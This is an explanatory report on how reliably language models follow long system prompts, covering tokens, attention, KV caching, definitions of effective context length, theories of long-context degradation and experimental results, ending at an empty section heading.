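# Long system prompts: how much of the context window models use reliably, what length costs in time, and how prompts are compressed

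## What a system prompt is and what the length of a context window measures

A system prompt is text that a company or developer places before every conversation with a language model. It sets out the model's role, the rules it must follow, the tone it should take and the requests it should refuse. Users usually don't see it. An airline's support assistant might run on a general-purpose model with a system prompt covering refunds, how to handle passport numbers, and when to hand over to a human agent. Many products keep all these rules in one text, called a consolidated system prompt, which can run to many thousands of tokens (the units in which models process text). The alternative is to store the rules in separate pieces and load each piece only when a conversation needs it.

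Every model also has a context window, an advertised limit on how much text it accepts at once. In the leading models of late 2026, that limit is about a million tokens. Even a very long system prompt is small by comparison, but a model may not follow everything that fits. How well it uses a text of a given length has to be measured separately.

### What goes into one request

A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. The teaching slides *Anatomy of a Conversation* (2025) equate 200,000 tokens with 150,000 words, or 300 to 600 pages.

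The model keeps nothing between requests. When a user types a fifth message, the product's software resends the system prompt, the descriptions of any tools the model may call (such as a web search or a booking database), and the four earlier messages with their answers, along with the new message. *Anatomy of a Conversation* shows that a conversation is a growing list of messages, each with a role label such as "system", "user" or "assistant". The software joins this list into one sequence of tokens, with markers between the parts and the system prompt near the start.

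According to *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the system prompt, the messages, the tool definitions and the model's output all count toward the window, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer. The system prompt therefore shares the window with a growing conversation history. A 10,000-token system prompt makes up nearly all of a first request, but only a seventh of a later one that also carries 60,000 tokens of conversation. By then, most of those 60,000 tokens come between the system prompt's instructions and the user's latest question.

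### How the model processes the request

The rules in a system prompt influence an answer through attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different tokens. For each token, the model multiplies a list of numbers representing that token by three learned matrices and so obtains three new lists: a query, a key and a value. The query stands roughly for what the token needs from the rest of the text, the key for what a token has to offer, and the value for the content it passes on. The model compares the current token's query with the key of every token up to and including the current one, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In symbols:

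$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, stacked as rows. The product of Q with the transpose of K holds every query-key score, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by the square root of d keeps the scores in a manageable range. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 would receive weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. In models that generate text from left to right, a mask removes the scores for later tokens. The model repeats this operation many times in parallel in each of dozens of layers. A rule about refunds therefore affects the answer through these weighted averages, either directly or through tokens in between that already carry information from it.

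A model answers a request in two stages. The first, prefill, processes all the input tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. The second, decoding, generates the rest one token at a time. Generating each token requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it, which the serving software stores in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) puts the size of this cache at 500 KB per token for Meta's large Llama-3.1-405B model, or about 5 GB for a 10,000-token system prompt.

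Prompt length affects prefill and decoding differently. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), a study of serving speed, describes prefill as limited by computation and decoding as limited by memory bandwidth, since every decoding step reads the whole cache. The effect of a long prompt is first noticeable in prefill, because the number of query–key scores grows with the square of the input length. Users experience this delay as time to first token (TTFT), which *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) defines as the wait from submitting a request to receiving the first output token.

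Because the model processes text from left to right, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If a thousand conversations open with the same 10,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are identical in all of them, so the software can compute them once and store them. This is called prompt caching or prefix caching, and *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) gives system prompts as a standard example of text worth caching. Caching avoids repeating the prefill, but attention still has to cover the full prompt, and Anthropic notes that cached text still occupies the window.

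### Four lengths that share a name

People use "context length" for at least four quantities, and much of the confusion about long prompts comes from reading one as another.

The nominal window is the largest number of tokens a model is advertised to accept in one request. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and the company's other current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification page for a 2026 model, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and the remaining 128,000 are for output. The same model can have different windows in different products. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5 in the chat product and a million in Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

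Training lengths are the lengths of the texts the model learned from, and most of these are short. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), a paper on training data, reports that over 95% of pre-training tokens come in sequences of 8,192 tokens or fewer. Its examples include DeepSeek-V3, whose developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096 and then on about 126 billion more, under one percent of the total, to extend the context. Some developers use a larger share. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a last stage of 0.9 trillion tokens, out of about 12 trillion, that extends the window to a million tokens, though that stage also adds reasoning and agent data.

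A model's nominal window can exceed every length used in its training. *TuringLLM* (2026) describes a model, Turing-20B-A2B, that was first trained on about 9.5 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096. Its developers then trained it for 5,000 steps at 32K (about 32,000 tokens) and another 5,000 at 128K, about 84 billion tokens in total, calculated from the paper's batch size. They then extended the nominal window to 512K, four times the longest training length, without further training. They did this by rescaling the numbers that encode each token's position, using a method called YaRN.

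Actual requests are usually far shorter than the context window, and their length depends heavily on the product. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, released a year of records from a commercial platform that runs models for outside developers. The records cover 6.12 billion requests with 35.8 trillion input tokens, or about 5,850 per request. Agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task, send much more. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, examined 11.7 million requests on a large agent platform and found a median input of 70,026 tokens and a median output of 188. One request in ten had more than 229,000 input tokens. The commercial platform's figure is a mean, so it isn't strictly comparable with these medians. A heavy tail of very long prompts raises that mean, so the typical request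 there is probably shorter than 5,850 tokens. For most deployed systems, the lengths that matter run from a few thousand tokens to a few hundred thousand, and million-token requests are a rarer concern.

Effective context length is the longest input at which a model still meets a stated standard on a stated task. Of the four, this is the one a developer with a long system prompt needs to know. It depends on the task and the standard, so no specification page can give it as a single number.

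### Effective length is a threshold on a curve

Suppose someone tests a model on the same task at seven input lengths and gets the following results. The numbers are invented.

| Input length (tokens) | 1K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 97% | 96% | 93% | 89% | 84% | 70% |

One reasonable standard is that the model should keep at least 85% of its short-input performance. Since 85% of 98 is 83.3, the model passes at 64K and fails at 128K, so its effective length is 64K. Another reasonable standard is a fixed threshold of 95% accuracy. By that standard, the same model passes at 8K and fails at 16K, so its effective length is 8K, one-eighth as long. A different model that scored 94% at every length would have no effective length by the second standard, even though its accuracy didn't fall as the input grew.

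Both kinds of cut-off are in use. *RULER* (2024), a set of 13 synthetic tasks such as finding planted facts and counting frequent words in a long text, uses a fixed cut-off of 85.6%, which is what an older model, Llama2-7B, scored at 4K. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025), a test in which the question shares few words with the fact it asks about, uses a relative cut-off of 85% of the model's own score on short inputs. The two disagree on real scores much as they do in the invented case. *TuringLLM* reports RULER scores of 93.8 at 8K, 90.0 at 64K, 84.9 at 128K, 81.3 at 256K and 77.4 at 512K. The model's effective length is 64K by the fixed cut-off, which it misses by less than a point at 128K. Its effective length is 256K by the relative cut-off, with the 8K score as the base.

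A fixed bar doesn't separate how good a model is at the task from how much its score drops as the input grows. Two of the older models in *RULER* show the difference. LWM, with a claimed window of a million tokens, was already below the bar at 4K, where it scored 82.3, but it had lost only about a fifth of that score by 128K. Qwen2-72B passed comfortably up to 32K but had lost 45% of its 4K score by 128K. To measure the loss separately, *100-LongBench* (2025) subtracts the average score on short inputs (the "base ability") from the score at a given length, then divides by that average. In the invented table, the result at 64K is (84 − 98) / 98, a loss of about 14%.

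Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, defines effective context as the longest tested length at which a chosen metric, for a chosen task and operating condition, stays at or above a chosen threshold. Effective context therefore depends on the task as well as the threshold. Verma ran several tasks on one small model, Qwen3-8B, with 30 trials at each length. The model retrieved four planted items without error up to 28,000 tokens. On a task that required it to follow a variable through six reassignments scattered across the text, it was correct in all 30 trials at 2,000 tokens, 9 at 16,000 and 10 at 28,000. Two larger models of the same family made no errors on the tracking task at any tested length, so the weakness is specific to that model on that task, not a general effect of long inputs. Verma also advises reporting the length at which performance falls below the threshold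 as a range, since tests at 2,000 and 16,000 tokens can't show where between them the drop occurred.

A strict standard seems right for system prompts. Keeping 85% of short-input performance is a sensible threshold for comparing models in research, but a model with 84% accuracy is wrong about one time in six, and an airline would not accept that error rate for its rule on passport numbers. Retrieval tests also differ from following a system prompt, because the test question asks for the planted fact. A user who asks about a delayed flight gives no hint that a rule on passport numbers exists, but the model still has to apply it along with all the others. A high retrieval score at 100,000 tokens is therefore weak evidence that a model will obey a 10,000-token prompt.

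### Why developers put the rules in one prompt

Keeping all the rules in one system prompt has several advantages. A lawyer can read the whole document, an engineer can compare today's version with last week's, and a change takes effect everywhere at once. Every rule is present in every conversation, including those where nobody would have guessed that it mattered. If the rules are in separate files, software or the model itself must first select the relevant ones, and a mistake there can leave out a rule that the conversation needs. Prompt caching is another reason to use a single prompt, because it works best when the opening never changes.

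Companies do use retrieval for other material. Claude's Projects feature, for example, loads only the relevant parts of a user's stored documents. On the support page that describes this, Anthropic also advises users to keep their project instructions concise. In its developer documentation, Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect it calls "context rot".

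A developer can't tell from a warning like that whether 3,000 tokens of rules are safe and 30,000 are not. The developer first needs to know how much less often a model obeys a given rule as the prompt around it grows, and whether the added length or the added rules cause the drop. The next things to know are how much longer users wait for the first token, how much more each request costs, and how much of the added wait and cost caching removes. Finally, the developer needs to know whether the prompt can be shortened safely, since a method that halves the tokens and preserves the general sense may still drop a "not" that a rule depends on.

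## Why models might use long instructions less well: the theoretical accounts

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why a model might follow a rule less reliably as the text around it grows. The rule may receive a smaller share of attention (dilution). It may lie at a distance that was rare in training (training exposure), or in a part of the input that the architecture disfavors (position bias). Other text may also compete with it (interference). More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different remedies.

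### Dilution

Attention weights sum to one, so every added token takes some weight from the others. Suppose that one relevant token scores D points higher than each of n other tokens, which all score the same. Softmax then gives the relevant token a weight of

$$w=\frac{e^{D}}{e^{D}+n}$$

With D = 10, e^D is about 22,026. Among 2,000 other tokens, the relevant one gets 22,026 / 24,026, or about 0.92 of the attention. Among 200,000 others, it gets 22,026 / 222,026, or about 0.10. Its share falls because there are a hundred times as many other tokens and their small contributions add up, even though none of them resembles the relevant one.

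A modest rise in D offsets this. Holding the weight at 0.9 requires an advantage of 9.8 points among 2,000 tokens and 14.4 among 200,000. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that guaranteeing a fixed weight in the worst case requires an advantage that grows with the logarithm of the length. It also shows that if m tokens score within Δ points of the target, the target's weight can be at most 1/(1 + me^(−Δ)). Tokens that score close to the target therefore reduce its weight the most, while text that scores far below it has little effect.

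The advantage can't grow forever. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that when scores stay within fixed limits, as they must in a model with a finite vocabulary, every token's weight eventually shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of tokens. The wider the limits, the later this matters. The paper reports that in two of Google's Gemma models reading about 4,000 tokens of code, the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 5.7 and 5.8 points across attention heads (the parallel attention operations within each layer). A head with a gap of 5.8 can give one token among 4,000 at most about 8% of its attention. But the widest gaps were 14.8 and 32.7. Even a gap of 14.8 would allow a head to give one token among 200,000 about 93% of its attention, so some heads can still focus on a single token at the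 lengths people use today.

A single attention head that focuses on the relevant rule may be enough, if it copies the rule's content into later tokens where other layers can read it. But its output may also have little effect on later layers. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to pick out the one document in its input that answers a query, and examined its internals. As the collection grew from 500 documents to 10,000, or about a million tokens, the right document's share of one decisive layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The output as a whole shrank by only 36%, so later layers received a fairly strong signal that came almost entirely from other documents. At 5,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads still ranked the right document first for 33% of queries, but the heads' combined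 scores did so for only 6%.

Two changes together raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to 20%: multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the collection's size, and admitting only the 256 best-scoring documents to the later layers. The model restarts its position count at every document, so unfamiliar distances can't explain the collapse. But the collection included many near-misses chosen to be confusing, so the experiment can't separate the effects of dilution and interference.

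Longer contexts may dilute attention, but not simply in proportion to their length. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) describes a null model in which a passage's attention equals its share of the tokens, so going from 256 to 2,048 tokens should cut attention to a fixed passage eightfold. Yet on questions with the answer in a single passage, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, fell only from 63.5% to 57.0%. Learned attention scores evidently limit the loss when the model needs only one fact. On questions that combine several facts, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 30.5%, which fits the paper's suggestion that small losses multiply across steps.

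Letting a model reason before it answers does not reliably help it use long inputs, because each reasoning token reads the input through the same attention mechanism. Bansal and colleagues prove that a reasoning token can carry no more of the signal from the target, the information the model needs to find, than the token's attention weight on that target. They tested models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on finding one planted bug in code or one faulty entry in a transaction log. Reasoning helped on short inputs, but the benefit faded on long ones. Briefly retraining only the matrices that produce queries, using the input at hand, did help. The stored keys and values still held the information, but the original queries had not retrieved it.

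Dilution comes from softmax and is not inevitable in long text. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyzes entmax, an alternative to softmax that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. With entmax, attention stays concentrated at any length if only a few tokens keep a nonzero weight.

### Training exposure

A model can learn to relate tokens 50,000 positions apart only from texts that contain such pairs, and such texts are scarce. In a text of L tokens, L − i pairs lie i positions apart. A text of 2,048 tokens has 2,047 pairs of adjacent tokens but only one pair 2,047 positions apart, and shorter texts have none. In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted the distances between tokens in a public training corpus cut into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens. Distances up to 1,024 made up more than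 80% of the total, and distances of 1,536 or more made up less than 5%.

An and colleagues tested whether a model's effective length depends on how often a given distance between tokens occurs in training. They trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on 2K-token sequences and one on 4K. During training, they measured each model's effective length, the longest input in which it could find at least two of four planted numbers. The 4K model reached about 1,400 tokens after training on 400 billion tokens, while the 2K model needed about a trillion to reach the same length. But when each model reached an effective length of 1,280, that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in its training, so effective length followed the number of occurrences, regardless of the training window.

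The second test changes only how a trained model labels the distance between tokens. In a nine-token input, the distances from the last token to every token, including itself, are 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. The method, called STRING, relabels them 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, so that far tokens get distances the model is well trained on. It then adds a small offset to the far group, which keeps the nearest tokens nearest. Without retraining, this raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on the RULER tasks at 128K tokens from 66.6 to 81.7, and Qwen2 72B's from 53.7 to 84.6. The competing text was the same before and after, so dilution and interference can't explain the original shortfall on their own.

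*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a formal limit on how much training changes a model's attention to a position. The expected change is at most a constant times the product of the learning rate, the number of training steps, and the probability that the position contributes to the training signal. Attention to positions that almost never contribute therefore stays close to where it started. Training on more long texts would raise that probability, so on this account training can remove the problem.

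This account implies that models will have trouble using system prompts in long conversations, because the prompt is always the most distant text. When An and colleagues tested 13 open models, most failures involved facts in the first third of the input. The account does little to explain losses at short range, such as the drop that Dhara and Sheth found by 2,048 tokens, because today's models are constantly trained on text at that distance.

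Training with longer windows can also make models worse. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of long books, changing only the training window, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Scores on short comprehension and knowledge questions were best at a window of about 2,048 tokens, and prediction of ordinary text was best at about 8,192. Both got worse with longer windows.

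The proposed explanation is that a model needs to store less information in its weights when it can read that information in its input. More context can't raise the minimum amount of information the weights must hold to reach a given error rate, because the model can always ignore the extra context. In a control run with sequences of the same length but no long-range context, both the gain and the decline disappeared. In a separate experiment, models fine-tuned with relevant documents in the input did better when the test supplied helpful documents, and worse when it supplied misleading ones or none.

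None of the window tests used long inputs, so they don't show that long training windows make a model worse at following long prompts. A model that relies more on its context might follow a system prompt more closely, though it might also give more weight to misleading text elsewhere in the window. The tested models were small, and large developers usually add long sequences only near the end of training, so the peaks at 2,048 and 8,192 probably don't apply to those developers' models.

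### Position bias

The causal mask, which stops each token from reading later ones, gives early tokens an advantage that grows with each layer. If three tokens each attend equally to themselves and to every token before them, the third token is an even mix of all three after one layer. After two layers, the first token's share is 0.61, the second's 0.28 and the third's 0.11, because the second and third tokens already contained some of the first. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the first token's share approaches one as the number of attention layers grows.

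Real models don't collapse like this, largely because of residual connections, which add each layer's result to a token's existing representation instead of replacing it. If each layer in the example keeps half of the old representation, the shares after two layers become 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44, so the middle token has the least influence. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) prove that, in general, the mask shifts influence toward the start and residual connections shift it toward the end. Position encodings, which mark each token's position, add to the shift toward the end when they favor nearby tokens. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average mismatch between predicted and measured influence was 0.09 for this theory, compared with 0.62 for a theory with attention alone.

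Researchers disagree about how much of the bias exists before training. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the U-shape in a 24-layer model with random weights, with or without rotary position encoding, the most common kind. A small change at the peak affected the final token about 100 times as strongly as one in the trough, and about 1,000 times as strongly after ordinary training. These figures don't measure accuracy, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that training could never overcome the bias.

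Other experiments suggest a larger role for training data. In small networks that Wu and colleagues trained, accuracy dipped in the middle only when the right answers in the training data were clustered at the first and last positions. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) reports a similar dip in GPT-2 models trained both to recall a whole list and to recall its latest items. The architecture probably biases models toward certain positions, and the training data can strengthen or offset that bias.

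The predicted effect on a system prompt changes as the conversation grows. In the first request, a long prompt fills nearly the whole input, so the rules in its middle fall in the trough, where models use information least well. Later, the whole prompt is near the start of the input, which should help models use it. Under the training-exposure account, however, the start is the worst position.

### Interference

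A model may also fail to apply a rule because other text in the prompt resembles or contradicts it. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in inputs of up to 32K tokens and asked for the code. A 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly at least 96% of the time at every length from 8K to 32K when the filler was neutral, but between 11% and 21% of the time when the filler was made of statements in the same form.

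The second figure is hard to interpret because, at 32K tokens, about 50 of the competing statements gave a different code for the river and nothing marked any of them as false, so no reader could have done well. When the competing statements were all about other things, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100% in inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the longest for which such a comparison was possible. The experiment is good evidence that, in simple retrieval, contradictions reduce accuracy and neutral text does little harm, but it is weaker evidence that similarity alone does harm.

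*Unable to Forget* (2025) tests models on input that repeatedly updates the same item, and the model must report the latest value. According to Liu's summary, accuracy falls toward zero with the logarithm of the number of updates. A larger context window doesn't directly help. Long system prompts can contain the same pattern, for instance when someone adds a new refund rule without deleting the old one.

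Interference works partly through dilution, because a rival statement draws nearly as much attention as the right one. In Liu's trials on five models, the share of attention left on the right statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. In one model, the loss stayed near zero until that share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. This may be why moderate dilution often has no visible effect. However, all five models were small, and the finding is a correlation.

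### Where the predictions differ

| Account | Does neutral added text do harm? | Does the content of the added text matter? | Could training remove the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Yes, once the score advantage is too small for the length | Yes, near ties cost most | Training can postpone it; softmax prevents a full cure |
| Training exposure | Yes, if it pushes the rule to a rarely trained distance | No | Yes, with enough long texts |
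| Position bias | Only if it leaves the rule in a weak position | No | Perhaps in part |
| Interference | No | Yes, it is the whole cause | Unknown |

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) blocked all attention to the filler but kept the distance it created. Accuracy still fell, by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens. Blocked tokens can neither dilute attention nor distract the model, so distance is the likely cause.

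Liu repeated the procedure on the retrieval task, where blocking the filler lowered the score by 46 percentage points at 32K tokens and leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Training doesn't include long empty gaps, so the procedure probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary length. But added length can still lower accuracy. On multiple-choice exam questions, 4,096 tokens of blank space cut one small model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral text cut it only to 57.5%.

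Which edits would help a developer most depends on which account is right. If dilution or distance causes the problem, cutting any 5,000 tokens from a prompt should help somewhat, even if they are harmless background. If interference causes it, cutting harmless background would help little, and removing one outdated refund rule could help more.

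## Experiments that lengthen the input

None of these accounts predicts how large the loss will be at a given length, so researchers have to measure it. They keep the task the same, add unrelated text, and count the errors at each length. The effect of length is hard to isolate because a longer input often also adds work or text that the model could confuse with the relevant text. Some of the best-known figures combine these effects.

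### The early tests

The simplest design is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt released in 2023. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long document (the haystack) and asks the model about it. Models soon scored almost perfectly, which encouraged the belief that long inputs were a solved problem. *RULER* builds on this test. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) argues that the needle is easier to find because it is unrelated to the surrounding text, and that such an artificial task does not represent real ones well.

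In *Lost in the Middle*, also published in 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues moved the relevant passage to different places in the input. Models did best when it was at the beginning or the end. Later studies did not always find that models did worse when it was in the middle. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), Veseli, Chibane and colleagues point out that the studies that found this effect used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, while one that used about 100,000 did not find it.

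*AI-native Memory* (2024) reports that, by *RULER*'s fixed cut-off, GPT-4 had an effective length of 64K and ChatGLM only 4K, though both were advertised at 128K. *Needle Threading* (2024) measured how reliably models retrieve one or several planted items, and also found that most models' effective length was far below the advertised limit. All of these models are now old.

### Questions that share no words with the answer

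A model can find a planted sentence by matching words it shares with the question. *NOLIMA* removes this shortcut. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the planted sentence places a character called Yuki next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives accuracy for two small open models on this test and on a more ordinary question-answering task, QA-1:

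| Model and task | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, *NOLIMA* | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, *NOLIMA* | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |

As the input grew from 4K to 32K tokens, both models lost about 11% of their score on QA-1. On *NOLIMA*, the larger model lost 53% and the smaller one 87%. Part of this loss seems to come from unfamiliar distances between tokens. STRING, the relabeling method from the previous section, raised Qwen2.5-7B's *NOLIMA* score from 17.2% to 26.7% at 32K, but by only about a point at 4K.

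Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) notes that 72.4% of *NOLIMA*'s question-sentence pairs require outside knowledge, so a model can also fail because it doesn't know the fact. But a model that doesn't know where the opera house is would fail at 4K as well as at 32K, so missing knowledge alone doesn't explain the decline.

Chroma sells a search database, so it has some interest in showing that long prompts work badly. It ran its own version of the test on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with questions that needed no outside knowledge. For each question it wrote eight planted sentences, some closer in meaning to the question than others, and tested each at eight input lengths. At short lengths, the stronger models did well even with the distant sentences. As the input grew, accuracy fell sooner on the distant sentences than on the close ones. The question and the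 planted sentence stayed the same, so the added text must have caused the decline.

The content of the added text mattered too. For a question about the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, Chroma added near-misses, such as advice from a college professor. One near-miss lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew with input length, much as the interference account predicts. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the filler's sentences, and Chroma doesn't know why. Since the text of a system prompt is in order, finding information in it may be harder than in shuffled filler.

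Chroma also compared two versions of 306 questions about a user's chat history. The full version included the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, and the short version included only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better on the short version. Letting models reason first raised scores on both versions, but a gap remained. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the full history also contains near-misses and the model has to search it. But a developer who trims a prompt changes all of these things together too.

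### When the work grows with the input

Paulsen's *Context Is What You Need* (2025) reports the worst results. Some leading models failed with as little as 100 tokens of input, most had degraded severely by 1,000 tokens, and all fell short of their advertised context windows, by as much as 99%.

Paulsen built the inputs from lines such as "Abigail Holmes has 19 red balloons" and gave 11 models four tasks: look up one person's count, add up the counts for one color or object, add up all the counts, and sort the matching people by name and string their counts together. Inputs for the look-up task, on which models did best, reached about 90,000 tokens for one model. Inputs for the sums and the sorting reached about 3,600 tokens at most.

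Each line takes roughly ten tokens, so a 1,000-token input means adding about a hundred numbers, and a 2,000-token input about two hundred. A model that read long text perfectly but made mistakes on long sums would produce the same curve. Paulsen also found that models did better when they had to pick out the matching lines and add those than when they had to add every line, even though picking them out is an extra step. At a given input length, the first task involves fewer additions, which explains the result at least as well as Paulsen's own explanation. Paulsen takes it as more evidence against long contexts, because the filtered list gives the model a shorter text for the final sum. The figures are a good reason not to ask a model to total a long table in one go, but they are poor evidence about how much text it can read.

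Chroma's copying test has a similar problem because the output grew along with the input. Models had to reproduce up to 10,000 repetitions of a word with one different word among them, and every model did worse as the text grew.

Verma's variable-tracking task avoids this, because it has six reassignments at every length. Qwen3-8B retrieved planted items perfectly up to 28,000 tokens but failed most tracking trials at 16,000 tokens and above. Verma also had the model find the most frequent words in the whole text, and it succeeded in 29 of 30 trials at 2,000 tokens and 27 of 30 at 28,000. The tracking failures seem to come from having to follow a chain of steps in which each depends on the last, rather than from the amount of text the model has to take in.

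The result also depends on the checkpoint (the particular trained version of a model). The two larger Qwen3 models made no tracking errors, and Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model about the same size as the one that failed, got all 30 trials right at every length. The cause of its success is unclear, because it replaces much of its attention with a different mechanism but also differs from the failed model in training, and Verma ran the two on different software versions.

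Verma had to discard one early test. Models found all the planted items 25% of the time when there were four and 85% of the time when there were eight, although finding all eight should be harder. With eight items, more of them were near the end of the text, where they were easier to find. A similar error with a more plausible result could easily have been mistaken for an effect of length.

When a question does require several facts, accuracy can fall at very short input lengths. In Dhara and Sheth's experiment with GPT-4.1, most of the drop described earlier had already happened by 1,024 tokens, where accuracy on such questions was 33.0%. They put the added text in front of the evidence, so the evidence stayed close to the question, and distance between the two can't explain the drop. Interference could, because the added text came from other items in the same dataset.

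### Failing with the evidence in hand

A model may be able to find the relevant text and still fail to use it. Du and colleagues, whose blocked-attention experiment appeared in the previous section, tested this more directly. They took short school math problems, exam questions, coding tasks and simple sums, and put the evidence for each at the start of the input and the question at the end, with essays in between. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word.

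With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam questions exactly, about as many as with short input, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%. Across the tasks, much of the loss came within the first 7,000 tokens. Du and colleagues then replaced the essays they had used to lengthen the input with blank space and moved the evidence to just before the question, which should be the easiest arrangement. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral-7B.

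Larger commercial models of the time lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o's score fell 7.0 points from 87.8% on the math problems and 1.0 point from 82.4% on the exam questions, while Gemini 2.0's score on the math problems rose 6.2 points.

The phrase "despite perfect retrieval" in the paper's title is a little strong. The model recited the evidence in a separate run, which shows that it could find the evidence when told to, but not that it did so while solving the problem. The paper's remedy suggests that it often didn't. Du and colleagues had the model recite the evidence first and then solve the problem from the recital alone, in a fresh, short prompt. On math problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Some of the gain is unrelated to length, since the procedure added 5.6 points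 even without essays.

### Beginning, middle and end

Veseli and colleagues suspected that studies disagreed about the dip in accuracy for information in the middle of the input because they had filled different shares of the context window. They tested six open models with windows from 8K to 128K tokens, filling between 6% and 100% of each window. They put the relevant sentences at the beginning, middle or end of the input and asked the model to judge whether a statement about them was true.

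When the input filled up to about half the context window, the models showed the familiar dip in accuracy for information in the middle. With longer inputs, accuracy for information at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or below it, while information at the end kept its advantage. When the window was nearly full, the models used information better the closer it was to the end.

A system prompt always comes first, so the halfway mark matters. The median agent request from the first section, 70,026 tokens, would fill 55% of a 128K window but only 7% of a million-token one. If the mark scales with the window, most products today stay well below it, but Veseli and colleagues tested no window above 128K. They also suggest that the pattern may arise because most training texts are short. If so, the advantage of coming first could fade at a fixed number of tokens, regardless of the advertised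 window size.

Evidence in the middle of a long input can leave a model less accurate than no evidence at all. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had five open models judge whether claims were true, with the evidence placed at 11 depths in filler text about llamas. On one set of claims, Qwen2.5-7B was right 62% of the time with no evidence and 82% of the time with the evidence alone. With the evidence halfway through 16,000 tokens, it was right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. With the evidence at the start, it was right at least 69% of the time at every length.

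The larger Qwen3-32B scored between 76% and 83% with the evidence in the middle, and it scored lowest at 4,000 tokens, not 16,000. Chroma, which also tried 11 positions, found no notable effect of position in its planted-sentence test. The dip is real, but its size varies so much between models and tasks that a developer can't assume it will occur.

### Newer models at up to 512,000 tokens

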